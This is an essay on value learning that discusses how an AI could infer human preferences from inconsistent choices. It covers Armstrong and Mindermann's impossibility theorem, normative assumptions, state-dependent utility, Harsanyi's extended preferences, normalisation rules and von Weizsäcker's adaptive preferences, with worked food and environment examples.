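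Many of the more stable participants came to rely on fewer facts as the study went on, and how an AI should treat this change depends on its cause. If they were tired, the AI should keep to their earlier, more careful answers, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. The study covers only hypothetical decisions by laypeople, over days rather than years, but the difficulty it describes is much more general.

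### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann turn this difficulty into a theorem. Let π be the person's policy, a complete list of what they would do in every situation. The AI knows π and the surroundings perfectly, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. It explains the policy with two things it can't see. One is a reward function R, which says what the person wants. The other is a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's reasoning, good and bad. An explanation (p, R) fits if

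p(R) = π.

Every reward function R fits the person's policy π, because a planner p that outputs π whatever reward function it receives gives p(R) = π. For example, someone who always takes the apple may love apples, or may hate them and be bad at avoiding them. As a result, the AI can't bound its losses well. Whatever policy it follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest loss possible under any policy and any reward function.

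Scientists often face many hypotheses that fit the data, and the usual remedy is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They then describe three explanations that fit any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing, so R is zero everywhere, and the planner simply outputs π.
- The person is perfectly rational at each step, and R gives 1 to whatever they do and 0 to everything else.
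- The person is perfectly anti-rational and always takes the action with the lowest reward, and R gives −1 to whatever they do and 0 to everything else.

None of these three explanations is a sensible account of a human being, but all of them are about as simple as an explanation can be. Running p on R gives π, so any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce π, and can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Given such a program, any of the three can be written in a few more lines, so a preference for simplicity can't exclude them.

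It also can't determine whether an AI should pursue a goal or its opposite. Suppose (p, R) is a sensible explanation of what someone wants and where they go wrong. Define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of its reward function and then does what p would do. Given −R, it reverses the sign back to R and outputs π. So (−p, −R) fits just as well and adds only a short instruction to reverse signs. An AI that chose this explanation would work against everything the person wants.

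Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the three silly ones, because it has to specify each bias and its size. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include many such details. The results on simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. But the argument from reversed signs doesn't need the conjecture. Even if human nature were simple, the AI would still have two opposite readings of it.

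Watching someone in many environments would not resolve this ambiguity, but it does help with another. Even when we know how a person plans, several reward functions may produce the same behaviour in one environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to results, what an algorithm learns will transfer to new ones, even if it hasn't fully identified the reward function. This is encouraging for an AI that must learn from several environments, but it works only after someone has specified how the person's choices relate to what they want.

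### What assumptions about mistakes can do

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing piece normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. In their poker example, Alice holds a hand that Bob could beat only with one unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. Two opposite goals could explain her call. She may want the money and judge from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will.

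We could settle the question by looking inside Alice's head if we knew which part of her reasoning represented her estimate of Bob's cards. In practice, we would watch what she does when she can see his hand, but this assumes that she then acts on what she wants. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that don't come from observation.

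The most common assumption in value learning is that people are noisily rational, so that they choose better options more often but not always. For two options it can take the form

ln(P(x) / P(y)) = u(x) − u(y),

where P is the probability of choosing an option. This turns inconsistency into information. If someone favours patient A 94% of the time, the gap in utility is ln(0.94/0.06), or about 2.75. If they do so only 80% of the time, it is about 1.39. The kidney study used a formula of this type to estimate how difficult each comparison was for each person.

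The assumption of noisy rationality works badly when a person's mistakes are systematic. It reliably identifies the best actions only for people who take those actions most often. Someone who eats the biscuits on their desk four days out of five and regrets it every time will appear to want biscuits. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites a 2022 result by Skalse and Abate that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the inferred reward function remains well defined even when it isn't the person's own. The designers may therefore see no sign of the error.

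*Supervised Reward Inference* proposes learning the link between behaviour and reward from examples, so that nobody has to write down every bias. But somebody must supply examples in which the right reward is already known, and deciding which reward is right requires normative assumptions. I don't think this is a reason to reject the method, but it means that a model can get better at predicting behaviour without getting better at identifying what people want, which is the standard Steiner asked for.

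### Test environments that change the person

Researchers could use simulations to learn what a person would prefer in environments that no living person has experienced. *What is ambitious value learning?* considers the most generous version of this idea, in which researchers can put a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and see what they do. Preferences in an ancestral environment would then be as easy to study as preferences in a modern one.

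A commenter objected that replacing the subject's memories would create a different person, because different life experiences produce different values. The records from many such simulations would therefore come from many people, and there is no reason why one complete and consistent utility function should fit them all.

One reply was to keep the person's real memories and add only new ones, starting from today. This makes the present person the reference point, which some would find arbitrary. It also doesn't settle which future experiences to add, and the order in which someone hears moral arguments may change the goals they end up with. The commenter then suggested that the AI learn in two stages. It would first learn only how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, for example in a safe place with time to think and talk. It would then learn the full utility function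 from lives that meet those conditions.

This proposal has its own normative assumption, that people may be wrong about anything except how they want to make decisions. The commenter admitted to being almost certainly wrong about that too. Still, the assumption seems better than noisy rationality because it relies on the judgements people make most carefully.

Ordinary questions can also change people's preferences. The kidney study's participants may have formed their views by answering, in which case the later sessions measured preferences that the earlier ones had helped create. Most methods don't account for this. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling people's errors assumes a fixed human policy, and instead tries to infer what someone wants while they are still learning how to get it.

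### What an AI can learn without full coherence

People who choose inconsistently still have many consistent preferences. In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed identifying these by ranking x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any condition. A condition is something that affects the choice but not what the person gets, such as the wording of the question or the order of the options.

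Suppose a canteen offers fruit on weekdays, and the AI has this record of one person:

| Fruit on offer | Listed first | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple, orange | Apple | Apple |
| Apple, orange | Orange | Orange |
| Apple, bruised apple | Either | Apple |
| Orange, bruised apple | Either | Orange |
| Apple, orange, bruised apple | Any | Apple |

No utility function over the three fruits fits the first two rows, unless the person is indifferent between apples and oranges. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the apple ranks above the bruised apple because the person never takes the bruised one when the sound one is available. The orange also ranks above the bruised apple. The person takes neither the orange nor the bruised apple in the last row, but the rule requires only that they don't take the bruised apple. The apple and the orange remain unranked because the person has chosen each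 when the other was available.

This ranking can't contain a cycle. Suppose it put x above y, y above z, and z above x, and the person had to choose one of the three. They couldn't choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. But they must choose something, so the cycle is impossible. The AI can therefore get a consistent ranking from inconsistent choices, though the ranking may leave some pairs, such as apples and oranges, unranked.

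However, the rule is fragile because a single careless choice permanently removes a ranking. A participant who attended all five kidney sessions saw each repeated comparison ten times. Someone who randomly departs from their usual answer one time in ten has only a 35% chance of giving the same answer all ten times. The AI can therefore rank fewer options as it observes more choices. Bernheim and Rangel would let an analyst discard choices given independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options, but this again requires a judgement about what counts as a mistake. The rule also counts a mistake as a preference if the person makes it every time.

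A set of utility functions can hold more information than a ranking with gaps. The AI keeps every function that is a reasonable reading of the person, and treats x as better than y only if all of them agree. Suppose there are two:

| Fruit | First function | Second function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | 1 | 0.5 |
| Orange | 0.6 | 1 |
| Banana | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Bruised apple | 0 | 0 |

The two functions rank every pair of sound fruits differently. But a coin toss between an apple and an orange has an expected utility of 0.8 on the first function and 0.75 on the second, so both rank it above a banana. Rankings of the individual fruits would not show this agreement.

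An AI with such a set can refuse the bruised apple on the person's behalf and ask about the rest. The gaps in the ranking don't necessarily make the AI vulnerable to money pumps, but it will sometimes have to act without an answer, and the set doesn't determine which of the unranked options to take.

Steiner's own proposal also uses several readings of a person. *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in the series that began with the 2021 post, proposes what he calls Relative Goodhart, in which one can only compare inferred values with other inferred values. On this view, optimisation goes wrong when it drives one reasonable model of a person away from the others. Relative Goodhart replaces Absolute Goodhart, the picture in which an AI aims at a person's true values and any miss may be disastrous. Comparing models with each other is possible, whereas nobody can compare a model with true values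 that don't exist.

The models can describe a person at different levels. "I like dancing" is about a whole evening, while "I like the taste of sugar" is about sensations that last a few seconds. Both can be accurate, but they conflict if an AI concludes that the person should stay at home and eat sugar all night. Steiner would resolve such conflicts by having the AI learn meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to act on. Here they include preferences about how an AI should model us. The AI needs some model of people before it can learn how they want it to model them, and Steiner accepts this circularity.

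Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to Steiner's approach. The explanation with all the signs reversed predicts behaviour as well as the sensible one, and if the AI counts it as a reasonable model, its models will disagree about everything. Someone has to exclude it before the AI has learned any meta-preferences. Steiner lists this kind of problem as unsolved, along with how to compare preferences between models that describe the world in different terms. In the comments, he says he is less interested than Armstrong in building imperfect models of people with the tools already available. The reader who had asked for a comparison with Armstrong added another difference, that Armstrong thinks the end goal has to be a utility function because agents that maximise one are stable when they reflect on themselves.

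Even with a good set of models, the AI needs a rule for combining them. Steiner imagines ten models of someone's taste in food, of which nine give a meal 2 out of 10 and the last gives it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so an AI that averages the scores would serve this meal over one that all ten models rate as perfect. An AI that used the median, which is 2, would serve the other meal. But a score of 1,000 is meaningful only if the models share a unit, and the person's choices don't determine one.

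## Putting the separate utilities on one scale

Suppose the learning has gone perfectly. An AI knows a utility function u_e for every environment that matters, and each one fits all the person's choices within that environment, including choices between lotteries. The AI still can't compare meals across environments, because the zero point and unit of each u_e remain arbitrary. The combined objective could be

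U(x, e) = a_e · u_e(x) + b_e

for any positive a_e and any b_e, chosen separately for each environment. The number a_e is the unit, which determines how much a difference between outcomes in e counts against differences elsewhere. The number b_e is the level, or how good life in e is when u_e(x) is zero. When a person chooses within e, every option has the same b_e, which cancels out, and a_e multiplies every difference by the same amount. More observations of this kind will therefore never reveal either number.

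For example, suppose apples score 0 and Doritos 1 in the modern environment, while apples score 0 and wafers 1 in the transhuman one. Suppose also that b is 0 for the modern environment and 0.5 for the transhuman one, and that the transhuman unit stays at 1.

| Outcome and environment | U if the modern unit is 1 | U if the modern unit is 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apples, modern | 0 | 0 |
| Doritos, modern | 1 | 3 |
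| Apples, transhuman | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wafers, transhuman | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The AI moves the person to the transhuman environment and serves wafers if the modern unit is 1, but leaves them where they are and serves Doritos if it is 3. The choice changes at 1.5. The same food is still better within each environment in both columns, and the transhuman environment is better in both columns if the person gets apples in either environment.

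So a ranking of environments is not enough. Someone who says they prefer the transhuman environment may be imagining the same food in both, or the best food in each, and the two comparisons can give opposite answers. A ranking of all four pairs of environment and food would be clearer, and it would be enough for an AI that can deliver any pair for certain, but not for one that has to take risks. The ranking is the same whether the modern unit is 1 or 1.4, with wafers first, then Doritos, then transhuman apples, then modern apples. Suppose an attempt to move the person and give them wafers works eight times in ten and otherwise leaves them in the modern environment with only apples. The attempt has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, which is higher than that of Doritos if the modern unit is 1, but lower if it is 1.4.

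### Lotteries over outcomes and environments

The separate utilities can be put on one scale if the person has coherent preferences over lotteries whose prizes are pairs of an outcome and an environment. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any prizes, so if these preferences satisfy its axioms, there is a single function U(x, e) whose expected value ranks all such lotteries. Only the unit and zero point of the whole function are arbitrary, and changing them affects no decision.

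Two answers are enough to fill in a column of the table, with modern apples set at 0 and modern Doritos at 1. The first question is what chance of modern Doritos, with modern apples otherwise, would be exactly as good as transhuman apples for certain. If the person says 1/2, transhuman apples are worth 0.5. The second question is what chance of transhuman wafers, with modern apples otherwise, would be exactly as good as modern Doritos for certain. If the person says 2/3, wafers are worth 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5. These values match the first column. Someone who fits the second column would answer 1/6 to the first question and say that no chance of wafers is high enough for the second. The question would then have to be reversed to ask what chance of Doritos is as good as wafers for certain, and they would answer 1/2. Each additional environment requires two more answers, so a scale for twenty environments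 takes 38 answers.

Few people could give these answers, though. Nobody has eaten a bliss wafer or had a body that enjoys one, so a person who says "2/3" has almost nothing to base it on, but Completeness still requires an answer. People violate Independence even when the prizes are ordinary sums of money, as in Allais's example. People also often choose one bet while putting a higher price on the other, so the value the AI infers for a transhuman life may depend on whether it asks for a matching chance or offers a direct choice.

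The proposal can also fail for people who can answer every question. A modern person may find artificial bliss degrading and think that even in the transhuman environment they would do better to eat apples. Their preferences over pairs can satisfy every axiom, so U exists, but it ranks transhuman apples above wafers, while the transhuman self's u_e ranks wafers above apples. No positive a_e can make the two rankings agree, even though this person's preferences are coherent both within each environment and over environments.

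### Bets and family budgets

Decision theorists ran into this problem while trying to measure beliefs. The standard method is to offer bets. If someone would rather win $100 if it rains than $100 if it stays dry, they presumably think rain is more likely. But this assumes that $100 is worth the same to them in either case. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses a counterexample that the economist Robert Aumann raised in letters to Savage. Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and someone wants to use his bets to learn how likely he thinks she is to survive.

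Suppose he thinks the chances are even, but any sum of money would be worth half as much to him as a widower. He values a dollar on her survival twice as much as a dollar on her death, so an observer who ignores this will conclude that he gives her a 2/3 chance. In general, his bets maximise

Σ π(s) · u_s(f(s)),

where π(s) is the probability he gives to state s, f(s) is what the bet pays in that state, and u_s is his utility for money there. The bets reveal only the product of π(s) and u_s. If we double u_s for one state, halve its probability and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, he makes the same bets. The observer therefore can't tell whether he thinks a state unlikely or cares little about money in it. Nor do the bets show how much he wants his wife to live, because adding any b_s to his utility in the state where she survives adds the same amount to the value of every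 bet.

Sometimes the observer can at least tell that something is wrong. In one of Baccelli's variations, Mr Smith would become more cautious after his wife's death, so his utility for x dollars would be x if she lives but √x if she dies. Suppose her death has a 50% chance, and another event, which can occur only if she lives, has a 10% chance. With $100 at stake, he prefers to bet on the 10% event (an expected utility of 10 against 5), but with $9 at stake, he prefers to bet on her death (1.5 against 0.9). He seems to change his mind about which event is more likely, although only the prize has changed. If he instead valued money half as much after her death, his bets would show no such reversal.

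The usual solution is to ask people for their preferences about situations that nobody can arrange. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) adds to the usual axioms the person's preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states, which must be consistent with their actual preferences. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) uses "state-prize lotteries", the lotteries over pairs described above with states in place of environments. The person must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms both for ordinary bets and for these lotteries, and the two sets of preferences must agree within each state. These conditions are necessary and sufficient for expected utility with a different utility function in each state. Mr Smith would have to say, for example, whether he prefers a 90% chance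 that his wife lives and he is poor to an 80% chance that she lives and he is rich. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices in this way.

Choices can help when people have some influence over which state occurs. Jacques Drèze was studying this by 1961, and economists call it moral hazard. For example, an insured person may take less care to prevent a fire. *State-dependent utility and decision theory* shows that these choices can sometimes identify what bets on uncontrollable events can't, but the identification may be only partial, and then we again need hypothetical preferences. People also influence their environments. An emigrant who spends their savings to reach another country gives some evidence about how they compare life there with life at home. But we can get such evidence only for environments people can already reach, and it also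 reflects the emigrant's mistaken expectations about life there.

In 1979 the economists Robert Pollak and Terence Wales described a similar problem with family budgets. Governments want to know how much more income a couple with a child needs to be as well off as a couple without one, and economists estimate this from what families buy. But purchases reveal only conditional preferences, which rank goods for a given number of children, while comparing welfare requires unconditional preferences, which rank combinations of goods and children. A couple who longed for their child and a couple who never wanted one might buy the same groceries, even though one couple is much happier with its situation.

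Suppose that childless couples with $3,000 a month and couples with one child and $3,600 a month spend the same share of their income on food. An economist who takes an equal share to mean equal welfare will say that the child costs $600. This assumes that the child affects the parents' welfare only through the budget, an assumption that fixes b_e without any evidence about it. Richard Blundell and Arthur Lewbel proved in 1991 that choices among goods can identify how such scales change, but not their level. The scales can still be useful for comparing material living standards. The parents' decision to have a child is better evidence about their unconditional preferences, though not all parents made that decision. Like the economist, an AI that has studied how people live in two environments knows only their conditional preferences, however detailed its records are.

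### Harsanyi's extended preferences

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi proposed that one person's preferences could supply the scale for comparing several people's utilities. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) explains the idea with Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. On Harsanyi's view, Makena also has preferences about being Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, and eating fish. These preferences are called "extended" because the options include who one is and what one likes. If Makena can rank lotteries over these options coherently, the expected-utility theorem gives a single utility function that covers both people.

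The idea can also be applied to one person whose preferences change. Greaves and Lederman mention that one could treat such a person as several "preference-slices", one for each set of preferences, and compare the slices as if they were different people. The options would then include being one's modern self with a taste for Doritos and being one's transhuman self with a taste for wafers.

One objection is that Makena can't be Laurence, so it is unclear what she would be preferring. Greaves and Lederman reply that people can prefer things they know they can't have. Someone with an incurable illness can prefer to be well, and we understand the claim that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. Greaves and Lederman represent each option as a possible world paired with the individual one would be in that world, which avoids positing an impossible world where Makena is identical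 to Laurence. The objection also seems less serious for preferences that vary with the environment, since a person might actually become their transhuman self.

Disagreement between standpoints is a bigger problem. Harsanyi thought that everyone ultimately has the same extended preferences. Suppose one person seems to prefer an adventurous life with a taste for adventure, and another a quiet life with a taste for quiet. Harsanyi held that we have left out the causes of their tastes, and that once we include those causes in the description of each life, both people should rank the lives the same way. If he were right, every standpoint would give the same scale, and the modern and transhuman selves would agree.

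Broome (1998) rejects this argument in *Extended preferences* because he thinks it confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. In his example, Olga values intellectual achievement more than high earnings, and Neil values high earnings more. The causes that made Olga prefer the academic life also made her prefer "being an academic, valuing academia and having the upbringing that produces this" to the corresponding banker's life. Neil compares the same two descriptions and prefers the banker's life. I think Broome is right, and his point applies at least as strongly to a transhuman environment, since whatever gives someone a taste for artificial bliss probably also affects how they think of people without it. Broome goes further and concludes that extended preferences can't support any comparisons of well-being between people. He sees this as a reason to doubt that preferences are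 our only source of information about well-being.

One might hope to use only the comparisons on which every standpoint agrees, but even this can fail. Greaves and Lederman construct a case with two people and two worlds, and it works just as well with the two selves in the food example. Suppose they rank the four pairs as follows, from best to worst:

| Modern standpoint | Transhuman standpoint |
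| --- | --- |
| Apples, transhuman | Apples, modern |
| Doritos, modern | Wafers, transhuman |
| Apples, modern | Apples, transhuman |
| Wafers, transhuman | Doritos, modern |

Each list is perfectly coherent. The modern self despises artificial bliss, and the transhuman self despises Doritos. They agree that modern apples are better than wafers and that transhuman apples are better than Doritos. Now let each self also decide what is better in its own environment. The modern self puts Doritos above apples, and the transhuman self puts wafers above apples. The result is

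Doritos > modern apples > wafers > transhuman apples > Doritos,

which is a cycle. The AI respected each self's judgement about its own life and followed the two selves only where they agreed, and it still can't construct U.

To prevent this, we can require every rational person to accept other people's preferences about their own lives, which Greaves and Lederman call the Principle of Acceptance. The modern self would then have to accept that wafers are better than apples for a transhuman, whatever it thinks of transhumans. The formula U(x, e) = a_e · u_e(x) + b_e assumes the same thing, because it adopts each environment's own ranking of outcomes. Greaves and Lederman argue that rationality, as ordinarily understood, doesn't require this, since Olga can rationally think Neil would be better off as an academic even if he disagrees. They conclude that a theory built on extended preferences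 must have one of three defects: it overrides people's preferences about their own lives, it leaves most comparisons between people undecided, or it relies on a strange account of how preferences determine what is better, in which the facts about one comparison depend on many others without any firm starting point.

Leaving comparisons undecided seems the least harmful of these options for an AI, as long as it decides some of them. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models comparisons between psychological states as an incomplete ranking and argues that this fits people's intuitions about one person changing over time as well as about different people. In the food example, the AI doesn't need to know the modern unit exactly. If every reasonable estimate lies between 0.6 and 1.4, wafers are the best meal it can offer for certain under all of them. But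 if the estimates run from 1 to 3, there is no answer yet, and the AI should say so before it moves anyone.

### Equalising ranges or variances

Another response is to choose the units by a rule, without asking about other environments. The simplest rule treats the gap between the best and worst outcome as equally large in every environment. Economists call this the zero-one rule, because it sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Another rule equalises the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares such rules, mainly for someone weighing moral theories against each other while unsure which is right, but the mathematics is the same for people's utilities.

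With only two foods in each environment, the two rules agree. Now suppose the modern environment has ten foods, with Doritos scoring 1 and the other nine, including apples, scoring 0. The transhuman environment still has only apples and wafers. The range is 1 in both. The variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in the modern environment and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the transhuman one, so the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5. To equalise them while keeping the transhuman unit at 1, we multiply the modern scores by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* and other works also discuss two rules that equalise the distance from the mean to the best or worst option, and the table includes both. The level b is 0 for the modern environment and 0.5 for the transhuman one, as before.

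| What the rule equalises | Modern unit | Doritos | Wafers | Where the person ends up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best minus worst | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Transhuman |
| Variance | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.5 | Modern |
| Best minus mean | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.5 | Transhuman |
| Mean minus worst | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | Modern |

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively favours equalising variances because this best satisfies a "principle of equal say", which gives equally credible theories equal influence over decisions. Its example against equalising ranges is Sophie, who gives 1% credence to a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% to a utilitarian theory on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. If the two ranges are equal, a lie is as bad on the first theory as those ten billion lives are on the second. Sophie must then tell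 a murderer the truth about where her family is, even though she is almost certain that she should lie.

The positive argument for variance is geometrical. Each theory's scores for the options can be treated as the coordinates of a point. A theory that scores all options equally lies on the diagonal line through the origin and has no influence on any decision. The further a theory lies from that line, the more influence it has. For a fixed set of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so giving theories equal influence means equalising their variances. A different measure of distance would favour a different rule, and one such measure favours equalising ranges. The paper also derives the variance rule from a version of voting power that accounts for how much is at stake according to each theory.

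The geometrical argument works less well for environments, because it assumes that every function scores the same options. The modern environment in the example has ten foods and the transhuman one has two, and distance from the diagonal grows with the number of coordinates. With equal distance, the modern unit would be about 0.75 and the person would move, whereas with equal variance they would stay.

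Equalising variance also lets foods that nobody wants affect the result. Suppose a shop sells nine modern foods that score 0, and it stops selling all of them except apples. The modern variance rises to 0.25, the unit falls from 1.67 to 1, and the AI moves the person to the transhuman environment, even though the person never ate the eight discontinued foods and never would have. Recalculating the scale for each menu also leads to cycles, in which a rule recommends A over B, B over C, and C over A when each pair comes up separately. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* therefore favours fixing the scale once, over all the options a person might ever face, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was before learning anything. The shop's decision then has no effect on the scale, but someone must estimate how likely transhuman menus were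 and decide whether eight kinds of turnip count as eight foods or one.

I also doubt that environments should get equal weight. Equalising people's utilities can be a matter of fairness, because we can treat people unfairly. The paper considers the objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory, and that if a decision has low stakes according to a theory, the scale should reflect that. This also applies to environments, so if food hardly matters to transhumans, a scale that makes it matter as much to them as it does to us misrepresents their preferences. A person's own judgement about a trade-off between environments, even a rough one, should therefore take priority over any of these rules.

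None of the rules can supply the level b_e either. The level doesn't matter when combining moral theories, because they all score the same options and adding a constant to one theory's scores doesn't change which option wins, but it does matter when an AI chooses between environments. The AI has to get the 0.5 from the person's own judgement of the two environments, which they make while living in one of them. Setting the mean score in each environment to zero, as statisticians do with standard scores, can give the wrong answer. In the ten-food example, it gives modern apples −0.33 and transhuman apples −1, so the modern environment would win if the person got apples in both, although the person said the opposite.

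## Testing whether the ranking of environments depends on where the person lives

A person who moves from one environment to another might then rank the environments in a different order, or keep the order but change how much they prefer one to another. To test for this, one must write down a separate ranking for each environment the person might live in and compare the rankings.

Suppose an AI always moves a person to the environment they currently rank first, waits until they have settled in, and then asks again. In each of the following three cases, the person has a complete and transitive ranking at every standpoint. In the first, the standpoints agree:

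| Standpoint | Ranking, best to worst | What the AI does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ancestral | Transhuman, modern, ancestral | Moves the person to transhuman |
| Modern | Transhuman, modern, ancestral | Moves the person to transhuman |
| Transhuman | Transhuman, modern, ancestral | Leaves the person there |

The person ends up in the transhuman environment wherever they start, and it doesn't matter which self the AI asks. Now let each self prefer its own environment:

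| Standpoint | Ranking, best to worst | What the AI does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ancestral | Ancestral, modern, transhuman | Leaves the person there |
| Modern | Modern, transhuman, ancestral | Leaves the person there |
| Transhuman | Transhuman, modern, ancestral | Leaves the person there |

Here the AI never moves anyone, so the starting point decides everything. Finally, each self may prefer another environment, in a circle:

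| Standpoint | Ranking, best to worst | What the AI does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ancestral | Modern, ancestral, transhuman | Moves the person to modern |
| Modern | Transhuman, modern, ancestral | Moves the person to transhuman |
| Transhuman | Ancestral, transhuman, modern | Moves the person to ancestral |

The AI never stops moving the person between environments. If each move costs money, the person keeps paying, as in the money pump, even though none of their rankings contains a cycle.

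With three environments, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign a favourite environment to each of the person's three selves. If the AI always moves the person to their current self's favourite, they end up in the same environment wherever they start in 9 of the 27 cases. In 7, they always settle, but the final environment depends on where they started. In the other 11, at least one starting environment leads to endless moving. The selves share a favourite in only 3 of the 9 cases with a single final environment. In the other 6, the person needs two moves to reach it from one of the starting environments. For example, the ancestral self may prefer the modern environment, while the modern and transhuman selves prefer the transhuman one. The AI then takes the ancestral person to the transhuman environment in two moves, each of which they wanted at the time, even if they initially ranked that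 environment last.

These patterns also answer a question left over from the 2021 exchange by distinguishing two cases the commenter compared. The commenter likened the ancestral self's refusal to move to always wanting the fruit one isn't holding. The fruit preferences form a loop of two, so the AI swaps the fruit forever. In the environment case, the ancestral person stays put and the modern person moves once, so the AI stops, but the final environment depends on where the person starts. The technique the commenter asked for, one that handles arbitrary starting points, would help only in the environment case.

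### When improvements cannot lead back to the start

Economists judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which is difficult if the economy also shapes those preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He proposes looking at changes that the person judges to be improvements at the time, and asking under what conditions a series of them can lead back to its starting point.

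In his model, a person's "basket", the quantity of each good they consume, shapes their preferences. Someone who keeps consuming basket x eventually has the preferences that x induces. The basket therefore serves as the environment, and ≻_x can stand for the person's preferences once they are used to x. An improving sequence is a list of baskets in which the person, once used to each basket, prefers the next one.

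Von Weizsäcker calls preferences adaptive if, for any two baskets x and y,

y ≻_x x implies y ≻_y x,

and the same holds with "at least as good as" in place of "better than". So if someone living in Berlin would rather live in Paris, they will still prefer Paris to Berlin after moving there. Fixed preferences satisfy this condition, and so do the selves who each prefer their own environment. The person who always wants the other fruit violates it.

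A small example shows how such preferences can rule out a circle. It uses the demand functions from von Weizsäcker's own two-good example, with convenient numbers. Someone eats r kilos of rice and n kilos of noodles a month, and w is the ratio of rice to noodles that they are used to. Their utility is

u_w(r, n) = −(w/r + 1/n),

so the more rice they are used to, the more they mind having little of it. Suppose they are used to 4 kilos of rice and 1 of noodles, which makes w equal to 4:

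| Diet (rice, noodles) | Utility when used to (4, 1) | Utility when used to (3, 2) | Utility when used to (2, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 1) | −2 | −1.38 | −1.1 |
| (3, 2) | −1.83 | −1 | −0.63 |
| (2, 5) | −2.2 | −0.95 | −0.4 |

At first this person refuses to switch to (2, 5) but accepts (3, 2). Once used to (3, 2), they accept (2, 5), and once used to (2, 5), they don't want to go back. No series of changes they would accept leads back to the start either. Someone used to (r, n) accepts (r′, n′) only if r/r′ + n/n′ is less than 2. The average of two positive numbers is never smaller than the square root of their product, so this can happen only if r′ × n′ is greater than r × n. Every change the person accepts therefore raises the product, which goes from 4 to 6 to 10 here, and returning to the start would require lowering it.

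The general theorem needs more than adaptive preferences. In the simplest version, which von Weizsäcker calls the class-room model, a person's preferences in each period are those induced by the previous period's basket. He proves that no improving sequence returns to its start if preferences are adaptive and meet three further conditions:

- Continuity: if the person prefers y to x, this stays true after small enough changes in y, in x and in the preferences themselves.
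- Non-satiation: whatever the person's preferences, they prefer y to x if y has more of every good that x contains.
- Regularity: an indifference curve joins baskets that a person finds equally good. With two goods, if two curves for different preferences pass through the same basket, they must either coincide or have only that basket in common.

With more than two goods, regularity must hold in every plane through the origin and two baskets. Von Weizsäcker adds a "triangle" condition, which requires that if x, y, z is an improving sequence, the person can also get from x to z through some weighted average of x and z. The idea is that people who resist change shouldn't need to take an indirect route.

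Conversely, a second theorem shows that preferences are adaptive under four assumptions. These are continuity, non-satiation, that no improving sequence returns to its start, and that what a person buys in the long run, at given prices and with a given budget, doesn't depend on their initial preferences. Under the same assumptions, there is a function V such that V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when some improving sequence leads from x to y. V also accounts for the person's long-run purchases. In the example, V is the product r × n.

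This could break a deadlock in which each self prefers its own environment. Someone used to (4, 1) and someone used to (2, 5) both prefer what they have, but a person can move from (4, 1) to (2, 5) by acceptable steps and can't return that way. Without V, an observer would see only that the two selves disagree.

The theory took decades to reach this form. In 1971, in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes*, von Weizsäcker covered two goods and conjectured that a long-run utility function exists more generally. Pollak, in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*, gave a counterexample in 1976. He showed that, for a class of demand functions with linear habits, such a function exists only if the long-run demand could have come from short-run utilities that add up across goods. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) extended his result to any number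 of goods, but at the price of assuming that improvements don't go in circles, which was what he then meant by adaptive preferences. His four other assumptions were:

- For any prices and preferences there is a single best affordable basket, and the set of baskets a person might demand is convex and doesn't depend on their preferences.
- More of every good is better.
- At constant prices and a constant budget, consumption converges to one basket, whatever the initial preferences.
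- Preferences are continuous.

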